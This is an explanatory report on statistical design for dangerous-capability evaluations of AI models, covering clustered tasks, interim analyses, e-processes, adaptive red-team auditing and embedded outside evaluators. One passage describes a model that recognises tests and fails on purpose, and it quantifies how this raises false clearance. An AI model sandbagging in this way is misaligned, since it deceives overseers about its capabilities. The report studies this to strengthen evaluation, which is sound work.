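Several studies from 2026 measured ρ on ordinary AI benchmarks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, which turns each school maths problem into many variants, and SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests advice on industrial maintenance and has about 45 questions built from each rule. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) looked at differences between pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and grouped the questions by subject.

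| What the results share | Study | Results per group | ρ | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problem | Zhou and colleagues | 5 | 0.74 | 4.0 |
| Maths template | Qiu | 10 | 0.74 | 7.7 |
| Maintenance rule | *DiagnosticIQ* | 45 | 0.90 | 40 |
| Prompt | *Who Gets Named* | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 |
| Software repository | Qiu | 20 | 0.04 | 1.7 |
| Subject | *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* | 859 | 0.001 | 1.9 |

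Repeated attempts and variants of one template are much more alike than patients or students in the same institution usually are. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* reports that ρ is typically between 0.01 and 0.10 in trials of teaching methods for health professionals. Tasks that share only a software repository fall within that range. A low ρ can still produce a large design effect if the groups are large. For one pair of models on MMLU-Pro, ρ was about 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5.

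These figures come from ordinary benchmarks, so evaluators of dangerous capabilities would have to measure ρ on their own tasks. For repeated attempts, a pilot with two or three runs per item may be enough. When Zhou and colleagues ran such pilots on half of their problems, the estimates of ρ were typically within about 0.1 of the value measured on the other half.

Qiu also tested whether a pilot can predict how much precision a test will lose. Drawing 100 maths problems from 10 templates, rather than from 100 templates, raised the standard deviation of the score from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points. A pilot on separate questions predicted the ratio of these standard deviations almost exactly when the formula allowed for the limited supply of templates. Without that adjustment, the formula underestimated the ratio by about a fifth.

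A high ρ can have a harmless explanation. Qiu grouped the competition maths problems in MATH-500 by subject and difficulty and found a ρ of 0.40. The score varied a lot when each sample had a different mix of these groups, but keeping the mix constant removed this problem. Evaluators should therefore set the proportions of easy and hard tasks first, and then measure how much correlation remains among tasks from the same source.

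### Ten families of three tasks

Suppose the 30 tasks in the running example are really ten families of three, and the model always succeeds or fails at a whole family together. Its number of successes is then always a multiple of three. Because the evaluators allow at most two successes, they clear the model only if it fails at every family. A model at the 20% threshold fails at all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, which raises the false clearance rate from 4.4% to 10.7%. A clearly safe model, with a 5% success rate, fails at all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, which lowers the rate of correct clearance from 81% to 60%.

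False alarms also become more common. The evaluators required 11 successes to conclude that a model is dangerous, and a model just below the threshold would get that many 2.6% of the time. With ten families, the same model needs to succeed at only four, which happens 12.1% of the time.

Families are usually less uniform than this. The next table assumes that each family has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which can represent any degree of correlation.

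| Correlation within families | Clears a model at the threshold | Clears the safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 8.6% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 75% |
| 1 | 10.7% | 60% |

False clearance is more common at a correlation of 0.5 than at 1. At 1, a model that succeeds at one task in a family also succeeds at the other two and exceeds the limit, but at 0.5 it can succeed at only one or two and still be cleared.

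The best solution is to use 30 families with one task each, which restores the original error rates without any extra attempts. If evaluators have to keep three tasks per family, they can count the families with at least one success. A model at the threshold fails the first task in a family 80% of the time, so it fails all three at most 80% of the time. If evaluators use 22 families and allow successes in at most one of them, they wrongly clear such a model at most 4.8% of the time, however strong the correlation. But this rule often fails the safe model, which passes 70% of the time if the correlation is perfect and only 16% if the tasks are independent. With ten families, no rule of this kind can guarantee a wrong-clearance rate below 10.7%.

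### Dependence between stages

Testing the same items in both stages violates an assumption behind the boundaries for interim analyses, which is that results after an interim analysis are independent of those before it. Suppose evaluators rerun the first 15 tasks instead of 15 new ones, and the model repeats its results exactly. Each success then counts twice, so a model meets the limit of two successes in 30 only if it succeeds on at most one of the 15 tasks. A model at the threshold passes 16.7% of the time.

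Combination tests need the same independence. When the two stages have equal weights and their z-scores have correlation *r*, the combined z-score has variance 1 + *r*. If *r* is 0.5, its standard deviation is 1.22, and a nominal 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis 9.0% of the time, even if the evaluators calculated each stage's p-value correctly.

If each stage attempts the same items once, *r* equals the intraclass correlation, ρ. More attempts per item raise *r* and the error rate, because both stages then measure the same items more precisely. With ρ at 0.5 and ten attempts per item in each stage, *r* is 0.91 and the error rate is 11.7%. If evaluators selected an elicitation method in the first stage partly because it did well by chance on those items, reusing them also preserves that advantage, whereas new items would expose it.

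New tasks from old families can cause the same problem. Suppose evaluators split the tasks from the ten families into two stages of 15, with at least one task from every family in each stage. If the model fails everything in the first stage, it is certain to fail everything in the second. A careful evaluator who counts families rather than tasks would give each stage a p-value of 10.7%. Combining the two as if they were independent gives 4.0%, which is low enough to clear the model, although the second stage added no information.

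Evaluators can avoid this by assigning whole families to stages, but they have to identify the families correctly. Qiu first divided GSM-Symbolic's templates into a pilot set and a test set separately at each difficulty level. No template appeared in both sets, but the templates came from only 100 original questions, and most of the questions in the pilot set also appeared in the test set at another difficulty level. Dividing by original question fixed this. Similarly, developers of a hacking test might have to trace its tasks back to the software flaws behind them.

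### Measuring progress in effective samples

For a test with grouped tasks, the information fraction at an interim look should be the share of the planned effective sample size, not the share of tasks completed. Suppose evaluators plan four tasks from each of 100 families, with a ρ of 0.5. The design effect is 2.5, so the 400 tasks are worth 160. The order of testing determines how much they know after the first 100 tasks:

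| First 100 tasks | Effective sample size | Information fraction |
|---|---|---|
| All four tasks from 25 families | 40 | 25% |
| One task from each of 100 families | 100 | 62.5% |

At a one-sided alpha of 5%, an O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function would allow an error of less than 0.01% at the first of these looks and 1.3% at the second. Evaluators who counted tasks would use the stricter boundary in both cases and might miss a chance to stop early.

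Later tasks from the same families do not necessarily invalidate the boundaries. Tsiatis and Davidian (2025) explain in *Independent Increments and Group Sequential Tests* that estimates have independent increments if they use the data as efficiently as possible. A plain average is that efficient when every family has supplied the same number of tasks, as in both orders above. A combination test would still be wrong in the second case, because it treats later tasks from the same families as independent evidence.

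If some families have supplied more tasks than others, the plain average is no longer efficient. Tsiatis and Davidian show how to combine the estimates from successive looks so that standard boundaries apply again, provided the analyst can estimate how strongly those estimates are correlated. Provost and Wahed (2026) estimate these correlations from the data without assuming a particular correlation pattern within groups (*Robust Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Generalized Estimating Equations*). But both methods rely on large-sample approximations, which are not reliable with only ten families.

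Medical researchers face the same issue in cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole clinics or schools to a treatment. *Decision aid and cost compensation influence uptake of PSA-based early detection* describes one about prostate cancer screening, planned for 1,614 participants in 125 medical practices. The researchers assumed a ρ of 0.1 and an average of 12.9 participants per practice, so the full sample would have been equivalent to about 740 independent participants. Partly because they could not know in advance how much the practices would differ, they planned an O'Brien-Fleming interim analysis at an information fraction of one half. They would then recalculate the sample size, using the inverse normal method to control the error rate.

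The formula for information depends on the type of outcome. Li and Jung (2022), in *Group sequential testing for cluster randomized trials with time‐to‐event endpoint*, proved that the usual survival statistic lacks independent increments in these trials and proposed an information fraction for it. For yes-or-no outcomes, like those of most AI tasks, *Simulate group sequential cluster-randomized trial with binary outcomes* documents a software function that takes the number of looks, ρ and the schedule of groups. Using it for AI evaluations would be an extrapolation, but it could let evaluators check a plan's error rate before testing a model.

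### Clustered errors and hierarchical models

Researchers have already applied some corrections for grouped data to AI benchmarks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended clustered standard errors, an older social science method. The analyst subtracts the overall average from each result and adds up the differences within each group. The analyst then squares each group's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of results. If results in a group tend to be high or low together, the group totals are large and so is the standard error. The method doesn't require a separate estimate of ρ.

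Miller adjusted the standard errors of results from Anthropic's models to account for questions that share a passage. On DROP, which has thousands of reading questions about a few hundred passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, a design effect of about 9. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%.

Clustered standard errors need many clusters to be reliable. Qiu estimated uncertainty by resampling whole software repositories, and the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. In medicine, *Minimum number of clusters and comparison of analysis methods* simulated trials in which clinics switch to a new treatment in turn, and found that a common robust method produced too many false positives with nine or fewer clinics.

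Clustered standard errors also give no useful measure of uncertainty when a model fails every task, which is the result most likely to lead to clearance. Every result equals the average, so the estimated error is zero and the confidence interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that standard intervals can collapse like this and are generally too narrow for small tests. For grouped questions, it recommends a hierarchical model that gives each group its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and estimates the overall rate and the spread between groups together.

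In the simulations, this was the only method whose intervals were reliable at every sample size. The comparison favoured it, because the simulated data came from the same kind of statistical model that the method assumes. The simulations also averaged its reliability over AI models of every ability, which does not guarantee a 5% limit on false clearance for an AI model exactly at the threshold. Evaluators who adopt the method should simulate that case separately.

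A hierarchical model can't be used to estimate the correlation from a test with no successes either. Suppose an AI model fails all 30 tasks in the ten families. If the tasks are independent, its success rate is below 9.5% with 95% confidence. If each family succeeds or fails together, the rate could be as high as 26%, which is above the danger threshold. The 30 failures are consistent with both possibilities, so the decision to clear the AI model depends on the correlation the evaluators assumed.

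They can get that information from earlier models' results on the same tasks. For SWE-bench, Qiu used published results from ten AI systems to predict the factor by which the standard deviation of a typical system's score would change if the tasks came from only a few repositories. With two or more repositories, the prediction was within 3% of the median factor for 119 other systems, but the factors for individual systems varied much more widely. When ordinary confidence intervals were widened using a pilot estimate of the design effect, they contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. The correction worked less well for the chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. For that measure, intervals for the most concentrated test contained the true value only 76% of the time. The measure matters for dangerous capabilities because many attackers can try repeatedly.

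Sometimes the correction does not change a study's conclusions. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of AI graders, reached the same ones whether it treated test items as separate or grouped them by source document. It also describes a bug that had made the analysis script silently treat items as separate for two tasks. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of groups next to the number of results, as Miller recommends.

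### Using the same test set repeatedly

A test set can also gradually lose its value if developers keep using its results to decide what to change. Suppose a developer retrains a dangerous model to remove a skill, tests each new version on the same 30 independent tasks, and releases the first version that passes. If ten versions all have a true success rate of 20% and their results are independent of each other, there is a 36% chance that at least one passes by luck. Real versions would tend to fail together, which lowers this chance. But a developer that trains specifically against the tasks the model solved could lower the score much further without making the model safer.

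Using test results to improve elicitation has the opposite effect. It makes the model look more capable than it would on new tasks, as does keeping the best-scoring method.

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to reuse a test set safely. The analyst works on one set of data, while a program controls access to a second. When the analyst tries an idea, the program compares its results on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it reports only the result from the first set. If they differ, it reports the result from the second with random noise added, and uses up part of a fixed budget. In an experiment on data with no real pattern, a classifier appeared more than 60% accurate on an ordinary test set, while the program correctly reported accuracy near 50%.

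That experiment had thousands of data points. On a test of 30 tasks, a score near 20% already has a standard error of about 7 percentage points from chance alone, and adding enough noise to hide individual results would make the score nearly useless.

For small tests, a sealed second stage is more practical. An outside evaluator keeps the tasks secret and runs them once, after the developer has chosen its final version. In the example above, a dangerous version would pass the open test 36% of the time and then the sealed test 4.4% of the time, so it would pass both only 1.6% of the time. The sealed tasks have to come from new task families, because training against the open tasks would also lower the score on close variants of them. If the model fails and the developer retrains it and tries again, the evaluator needs a new set of sealed tasks.

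## Plans that change while the evaluation is running

Drug regulators let a company change a trial midway if it planned the change before the trial began and kept the interim results from the people running the trial. AI evaluations often meet neither condition. Developers retrain a model after seeing its early results, and red teams (people who attack a model to expose its weaknesses) choose each attempt based on the last one. Evaluators can account for some of these changes by using different statistical methods, but others require them to start again.

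### What drug regulators require

The international rules for adaptive trials are in E20, the draft guideline that also covers futility stops. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. On June 25, 2025, the ICH Assembly endorsed the draft for public consultation.

E20 covers only "prospectively planned modifications" based on interim data. Before the trial starts, the company has to specify the number and timing of interim analyses, what may change, the rule for changing it, and how the final analysis will allow for the change. The guideline does not cover amendments proposed because of a surprising interim result, or changes based entirely on information from outside the trial.

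The company doesn't always have to follow its rule. Suppose it planned to continue with the more effective of two doses, but the two turn out about equally effective and the higher one has an unexpected side effect. Regulators would want it to be free to choose the lower dose, so the FDA's text generally recommends statistical methods, such as combination tests, that stay valid when researchers depart from the plan. If the method requires the company to follow the rule strictly, the protocol has to make that clear.

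The second requirement is that patients, doctors and the company should not know which group is doing better, even if the groups are labelled only A and B. Doctors who hear that a drug is doing badly may recruit fewer patients or put less effort into keeping them in the trial, and no statistical adjustment can correct for that. A change in sample size can also reveal the interim effect if the new size depends on it, because anyone who knows the formula can work backwards from the size to the effect. Companies can prevent this by allowing only two or three possible sizes, so that each is compatible with a wide range of results.

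An independent data monitoring committee, rather than the company, sees the interim results. Its members should come from outside the company, have no conflict of interest and play no other part in the trial. At least one should be a statistician experienced in interim monitoring. A separate group of statisticians prepares the figures. The committee then recommends a course of action, which the company should normally be able to carry out without seeing the data. The main exception is a recommendation to stop early, when the committee may share enough results for the company to decide.

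*Overview of comments received* (2026), which the European Medicines Agency published in February, contains responses from companies and patient groups to the ICH E20 guideline. EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, objected to repeated demands that companies justify adaptive designs, since a trial without interim analyses can also harm patients by continuing long after the drug has failed. It also wanted firmer rules, because E20 often refers to an "anticipated" rule, which EFPIA thought left it unclear whether a design was fully specified or just a range of options. EFPIA warned that methods that tolerate any departure from the plan may be so conservative that the trial loses the efficiency it was meant to gain. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the industry nevertheless praised the guideline overall.

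Breakthrough T1D, a diabetes charity, made the comment that best fits the situation in AI. It pointed out that trials of cell therapies often have a single arm and no blinding, and may be more likely to need changes midway. It asked for guidance suited to such trials. Most tests of a model's capabilities also have a single arm, and the developer can usually see the results as they come in.

E20 appears to still be a draft at the end of 2026. The FDA issued it in September 2025 marked "Not for implementation". The final guideline that the ICH Assembly adopted in June 2026 was a different one, an annex on good clinical practice, according to the Swiss regulator Swissmedic's notice *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*. After the Assembly's November meeting, RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported the adoption of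 another guideline, on how long medicines keep, in *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*.

### Changes to the model, the method and the behaviour

Retraining a model during an evaluation is in effect switching to a new drug during a trial. Suppose evaluators run the first 15 of their 30 tasks on an early version that succeeds 5% of the time. The developer then trains it further, raising its success rate to the 20% threshold, and the evaluators run the other 15 tasks on the new version. If they pool the results and, as usual, clear the model when it has at most two successes, they will clear the dangerous final version 25% of the time, compared with 4.4% if they had tested it on all 30 tasks.

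A plan can allow for retraining only by requiring evaluators to start over, with new tasks if the developer could have trained the model against the old ones. If the developer instead adds a filter outside the model, the capability results still hold because the model's own abilities haven't changed, and evaluators can test the filter separately.

Evaluators who find a better elicitation method need to start over only for that method. They may discover halfway through that the model does much better with a debugger. Its earlier failures provide little evidence about what it can do with the debugger. The plan can state beforehand that any new method gets its own full set of attempts and that the model must be cleared under every method. Like other methods added to a clearance test, the new one then cannot increase false clearances.

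Repairs are simpler to handle. If a tool was broken during some attempts, evaluators can repeat all the affected attempts. Repeating only those that failed gives the model a second chance to succeed, which can cause false alarms but not extra false clearances.

Interim results can also change how hard people try. Suppose a model at the threshold has two successes after 20 tasks, so one more would prevent clearance. If the evaluators carry on as before, the model has an 11% chance of having no more successes in the last ten tasks. If they stop looking for improvements, or start to argue about how to grade borderline answers, and its measured success rate drops to 10%, that chance rises to 35%. E20's secrecy rules are meant to prevent this. Evaluators could copy them by setting the tools and grading rules at the start and hiding the running total from the people who do the elicitation and grading.

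A model may also recognise that it is being tested and fail on purpose. If a model with a true success rate of 20% recognises half of the tasks and fails those, its measured rate is 10%, and the 30-task test clears it 41% of the time. A bigger test makes this worse, because it measures the wrong success rate more precisely. With 80 tasks and the same 5% limit on false clearance, evaluators could allow up to nine successes and would clear the model about 72% of the time. No stopping rule or correction can help, so evaluators need other evidence, such as a comparison of the model's results on tasks that differ only in how obviously artificial they are.

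The table sorts these changes by whether evaluators can plan for them. It extends the logic of E20 to AI and isn't an established standard.

| Change during the evaluation | Can evaluators plan for it? | Which earlier results still count? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early or adding tasks | Yes | All |
| Repairing a broken tool | Yes, by repeating the affected attempts | Those the fault did not affect |
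| Adding an elicitation method | Yes, with a separate count for each method | **None for the new method** |
| Letting a red team choose the next case | Yes, with suitable statistics | All, but for a narrower conclusion |
| Retraining the model | **No. This starts a new trial.** | None |
| Moving the threshold after seeing results | **No. This starts a new trial.** | None |
| The model starts to recognise tests | **No** | All are in doubt |

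E20 also asks companies to compare results from before and after a change, in case the trial has shifted. This check is weak in a small evaluation. If a model succeeds at one of the first 15 tasks and five of the next 15, the difference looks large, but with six successes in total, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 17% of the time.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

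An e-process lets evaluators stop an evaluation at any time, even in response to the results. It works like the bankroll of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the null hypothesis is false. If the null is true, the gambler's expected bankroll is at most one dollar no matter when they stop, so a large bankroll is evidence against the null.

Ville's inequality turns the bankroll into a test. If the null is true, the probability that the bankroll *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. For an α of 5%, the evaluators reject the null when the bankroll reaches 20. To see why the bound holds, imagine a gambler who stops on reaching $20. If the gambler reached $20 more than 5% of the time, the average final bankroll would be more than 5% of $20, which is $1. The rules keep the average from exceeding $1 when the null is true.

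In the running example, the null is that the model's success rate is at least 20%, and the evaluators bet that it is 5%. After each task, they multiply the bankroll by the probability of the result at a 5% rate, divided by its probability at a 20% rate:

- a failure multiplies it by 0.95/0.80 = 1.1875
- a success multiplies it by 0.05/0.20 = 0.25

At a true rate of 20%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.1875 + 0.2 × 0.25, which is exactly 1. At any higher rate it is below 1, so the bet is fair or unfavourable whenever the model is dangerous. Seventeen straight failures bring the bankroll to 18.6, and an eighteenth brings it to 22.0, which is enough to clear the model. Each success divides the bankroll by four, which takes about eight more failures to make up.

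| Successes so far | Tasks needed to clear, if their number is fixed in advance | Tasks needed to clear with the e-process |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 18 |
| 1 | 22 | 27 |
| 2 | 30 | 36 |
| 3 | 37 | 45 |

The e-process needs the extra tasks because it lets the evaluator stop at any time. An evaluator with a fixed plan has to commit to one row of the middle column. With the e-process, the evaluator doesn't have to choose a row and can continue for as long as the budget lasts. Even with unlimited tasks, a model exactly at the threshold would be cleared only about 4.6% of the time. By contrast, someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

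The e-process can need more tasks than the fixed test to clear a model. If a model has two successes after 30 tasks, the fixed test clears it, but the e-process has reached only 7.7, which is too low. The evaluators can still add tasks they hadn't planned, and six more failures would raise the e-process to 21.5, which is enough to clear the model. The e-process would always eventually clear a clearly safe model, with a 5% success rate, after about 33 tasks on average.

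If the evaluators have only 30 tasks, they clear the safe model 63% of the time and a model at the threshold 2.9% of the time. The two-look test that allows one success has the same power, but it clears a model at the threshold more often and uses an average of 20 or 21 tasks on the safe model, instead of about 19.

A badly chosen bet reduces power but doesn't change the error rate. If the model's true success rate is 10%, betting on 5% makes the bankroll grow so slowly that clearance takes about 190 tasks on average, compared with about 80 when betting on 10%. Evaluators who don't know what success rate to expect can update the bet after each task, provided they set each bet before seeing the next result.

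The guarantee holds only if a dangerous model has at least a 20% chance of success on every attempt, given everything that happened before it. Related tasks break this condition, because a failure at one makes failure at the next more likely. If tasks come in families of three that succeed or fail together, 18 straight failures count as only six independent failures, and a model at the threshold would produce them 26% of the time. In that case, evaluators should bet once per family.

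Changing the elicitation method partway through can also make the result invalid. If the first 18 attempts use a weak method, evaluators may clear the model before anyone tries a strong one. An e-process lets evaluators stop whenever they choose, but they still have to use a method strong enough to reveal the capability they are testing for.

### When the auditor chooses the cases

Red teams choose their cases to find failures, so the failure rate they find doesn't estimate how the model performs in general. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, worked out what can be concluded from such a search. They studied accuracy, not dangerous capabilities. They define a failure mode as a type of case that makes up at least a set share of all cases (5% in their experiments) and on which the AI system's average score is below a target.

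They test two null hypotheses side by side. The model's null is that there is no failure mode, and rejecting it shows the system is unreliable somewhere. The auditor's null is that by case *m* at the latest, the auditor will have found a failure mode and will keep drawing cases from one. Rejecting the auditor's null means the system has passed this particular audit.

The two tests use separate e-processes. The auditor bets against the model's null that the chosen cases will go badly, starting with the first case. The bet against the auditor's null is that they will go well, and it starts only at case *m*. Zhou and colleagues prove that starting this bet sooner cannot improve the test. Before case *m*, the auditor might still be about to find something, so any valid test has no more power than its error rate. Running both tests needs no correction, as with the two opposite nulls in the 30-task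 test.

Passing the audit doesn't by itself show that the system has no failure mode, because the auditor might have looked in the wrong places. The paper's main theorem gives the condition under which it would. Suppose that whenever a failure mode exists, the auditor's choices eventually settle on cases where the average score is below the target. Then, as *m* grows without limit, the auditor's null is true exactly when the model's null is false, so rejecting the auditor's null would certify that the system has no failure mode.

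In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated an AI system's answers. The system met the target of 85% accuracy in biology and physics, but in some versions it fell short in chemistry, with accuracy between 25% and 40% in the worst version and between 60% and 77% in the mildest. The auditor was a program that had no access to the subject labels. After each answer, it updated its prediction of where the system was weak and chose the next question accordingly. Each audit could use up to 250 questions, *m* was 40, and the researchers repeated every setting 100 times.

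The auditor found failure modes most reliably when it adapted its bets to the results and spread its stake over many possible starting points, because it usually needed some time to learn where to look. An auditor that knew the weak spot from the start could prove the failure in 15 to 25 questions. Auditors with a fixed sampling plan did much worse and often passed systems that had a failure mode. Those passes were formally correct, since the systems had passed those audits, but a reader could easily mistake them for proof of reliability. When there was no failure mode, every method usually passed the system, though the better auditors needed many more questions.

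The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as their housing and drug use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories and was below the 83% target in 11 of them. The adaptive auditor again learned to concentrate on the weak categories. Apart from an auditor that had been told where to look, the same betting method needed the fewest notes to show that the system was unreliable.

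Applying this to dangerous capabilities is an extrapolation that replaces the failure mode with a type of task at which the model is dangerously good. The theorem's condition is then the hard part. Suppose a red team would find the dangerous type of task in 60% of dangerous models. The test falsely clears at most 5% of those, but the other 40% will generally pass, so it could falsely clear up to 43% of dangerous models overall. Positive controls, which are models that evaluators know to be dangerous, can help estimate how often the red team succeeds, provided the new model's dangers are similar.

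The condition also concerns the long run. A program that occasionally samples at random will find any common failure mode given unlimited cases, but it may not do so within 250. Human experts offer no such guarantee. Zhou and colleagues suggest combining the two, using experts to find problems quickly and algorithms to cover what the experts overlook. Both may still miss a danger that arises in less than 5% of tasks, and an attacker could need only one rare kind of software flaw.

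If red teams write their own cases instead of drawing them from an existing pool, the conclusion applies only to the sort of case they tend to write.

### Searching for many behaviours at once

Automated searches can test hundreds of ideas about a model's behaviour, and some will look true by chance. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (November 2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied searches in which one AI model proposes patterns in another's behaviour, such as a tendency to write overlong summaries of famous novels. They found that existing search methods had false discovery rates (the expected share of reported patterns that aren't real) between 40% and 95%.

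The false discovery rate is more lenient than the familywise error rate. If a search reports 50 patterns and five are false, its false discovery proportion is 10%, but it still counts as a familywise error because at least one pattern is false. This leniency is reasonable for exploration, where a few false leads do little harm, but would be too great for a final verdict on a single dangerous capability.

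Madras and colleagues controlled the rate with a procedure called eBH, which ranks the hypotheses by their e-values (bankrolls like those above). With *K* hypotheses, it finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th-highest e-value is at least *K*/(*k*α), and reports the top *k* hypotheses as discoveries. With 20 hypotheses and a permitted rate α of 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 200, but four discoveries need only 50 each. The procedure works no matter how the hypotheses are related, which matters because a search tends to propose many variants of the same idea.

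Half of the queries went to searching for patterns and the other half to testing those patterns on new data, much as the final test in an operationally seamless trial uses new patients. This lowered the false discovery rate to about the 10% target, but the searches found 36% fewer real patterns on average for the same number of queries.

Part of that loss occurs because researchers have to set *K* before they know how many ideas they will test. If they allow for 100 and test only 20, each discovery needs five times as much evidence as necessary. The team's method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested, and it found more real patterns than the other methods that guarantee the same rate.

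To make this valid, DISCO gives the search program only the broad band that each e-value falls in. The program must stop testing a hypothesis once the e-value passes a set ceiling or the hypothesis has used up its allotted rounds. E20 similarly advises using only a few possible sample sizes. In both cases, coarse information leaves less room for interim results to influence what happens next. DISCO also assumes that the model's answer to a query does not depend on earlier queries, which holds for a fixed model but not for one that the developer retrains during the search.

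The main limitation for safety evaluation is that all this protects only against false alarms. A search that reports nothing has a false discovery rate of zero, however dangerous the model is. Madras and colleagues couldn't calculate the usual statistical power because nobody can list every behaviour a search could have found. They counted real discoveries instead, which is useful for comparing methods but doesn't show how much every method missed.

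### Monitoring committees and embedded evaluators

In late 2026, two AI developers gave outside evaluators a standing role inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff members had access much like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. OpenAI announced agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

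| | Drug trial's monitoring committee | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Interim results by treatment group | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each |
| Main task | Recommend whether to continue, stop or adapt the trial | Examine the company from inside and report | Assess the company within the agreed scope |
| Publication | Keeps interim results confidential | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
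| Company's control over what is published | The company reports the trial when it ends | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

A monitoring committee keeps interim results from the company so that the results can't influence the trial, whereas embedded evaluators get information out of a company that has already seen everything. The evaluators may notice that a developer retrained a model after a bad result, or tested it five times and reported the best run, but their presence alone does not stop the developer from reacting to early scores.

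METR's access is broader than a monitoring committee's, which is limited to a single trial. The right to publish matters more in AI than in clinical trials, because no regulator comparable to the FDA examines the full data before a model's release. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Redaction can still weaken a report considerably. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated from internal data how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR published its conclusion and said publicly that an earlier Anthropic risk report had understated the acceleration, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Delays are a separate problem, because a warning is less useful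 after a model's release than before it.

An embedded evaluator could also act as the monitoring committee for a single evaluation. It would run the sealed second stage, using tasks the developer has not seen, and keep the running total to itself. The developer would learn only whether the model had been cleared, needed more testing or had failed. The developer's staff could still improve their elicitation methods on a separate, open set of tasks before the sealed test began.

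Complete secrecy would be irresponsible if the model turned out to be dangerous, because the developer would need to secure it at once. Monitoring committees likewise break secrecy when they recommend stopping a trial. If the model is assumed dangerous until shown otherwise, stopping early for this reason does not raise the chance of wrongly declaring it safe.
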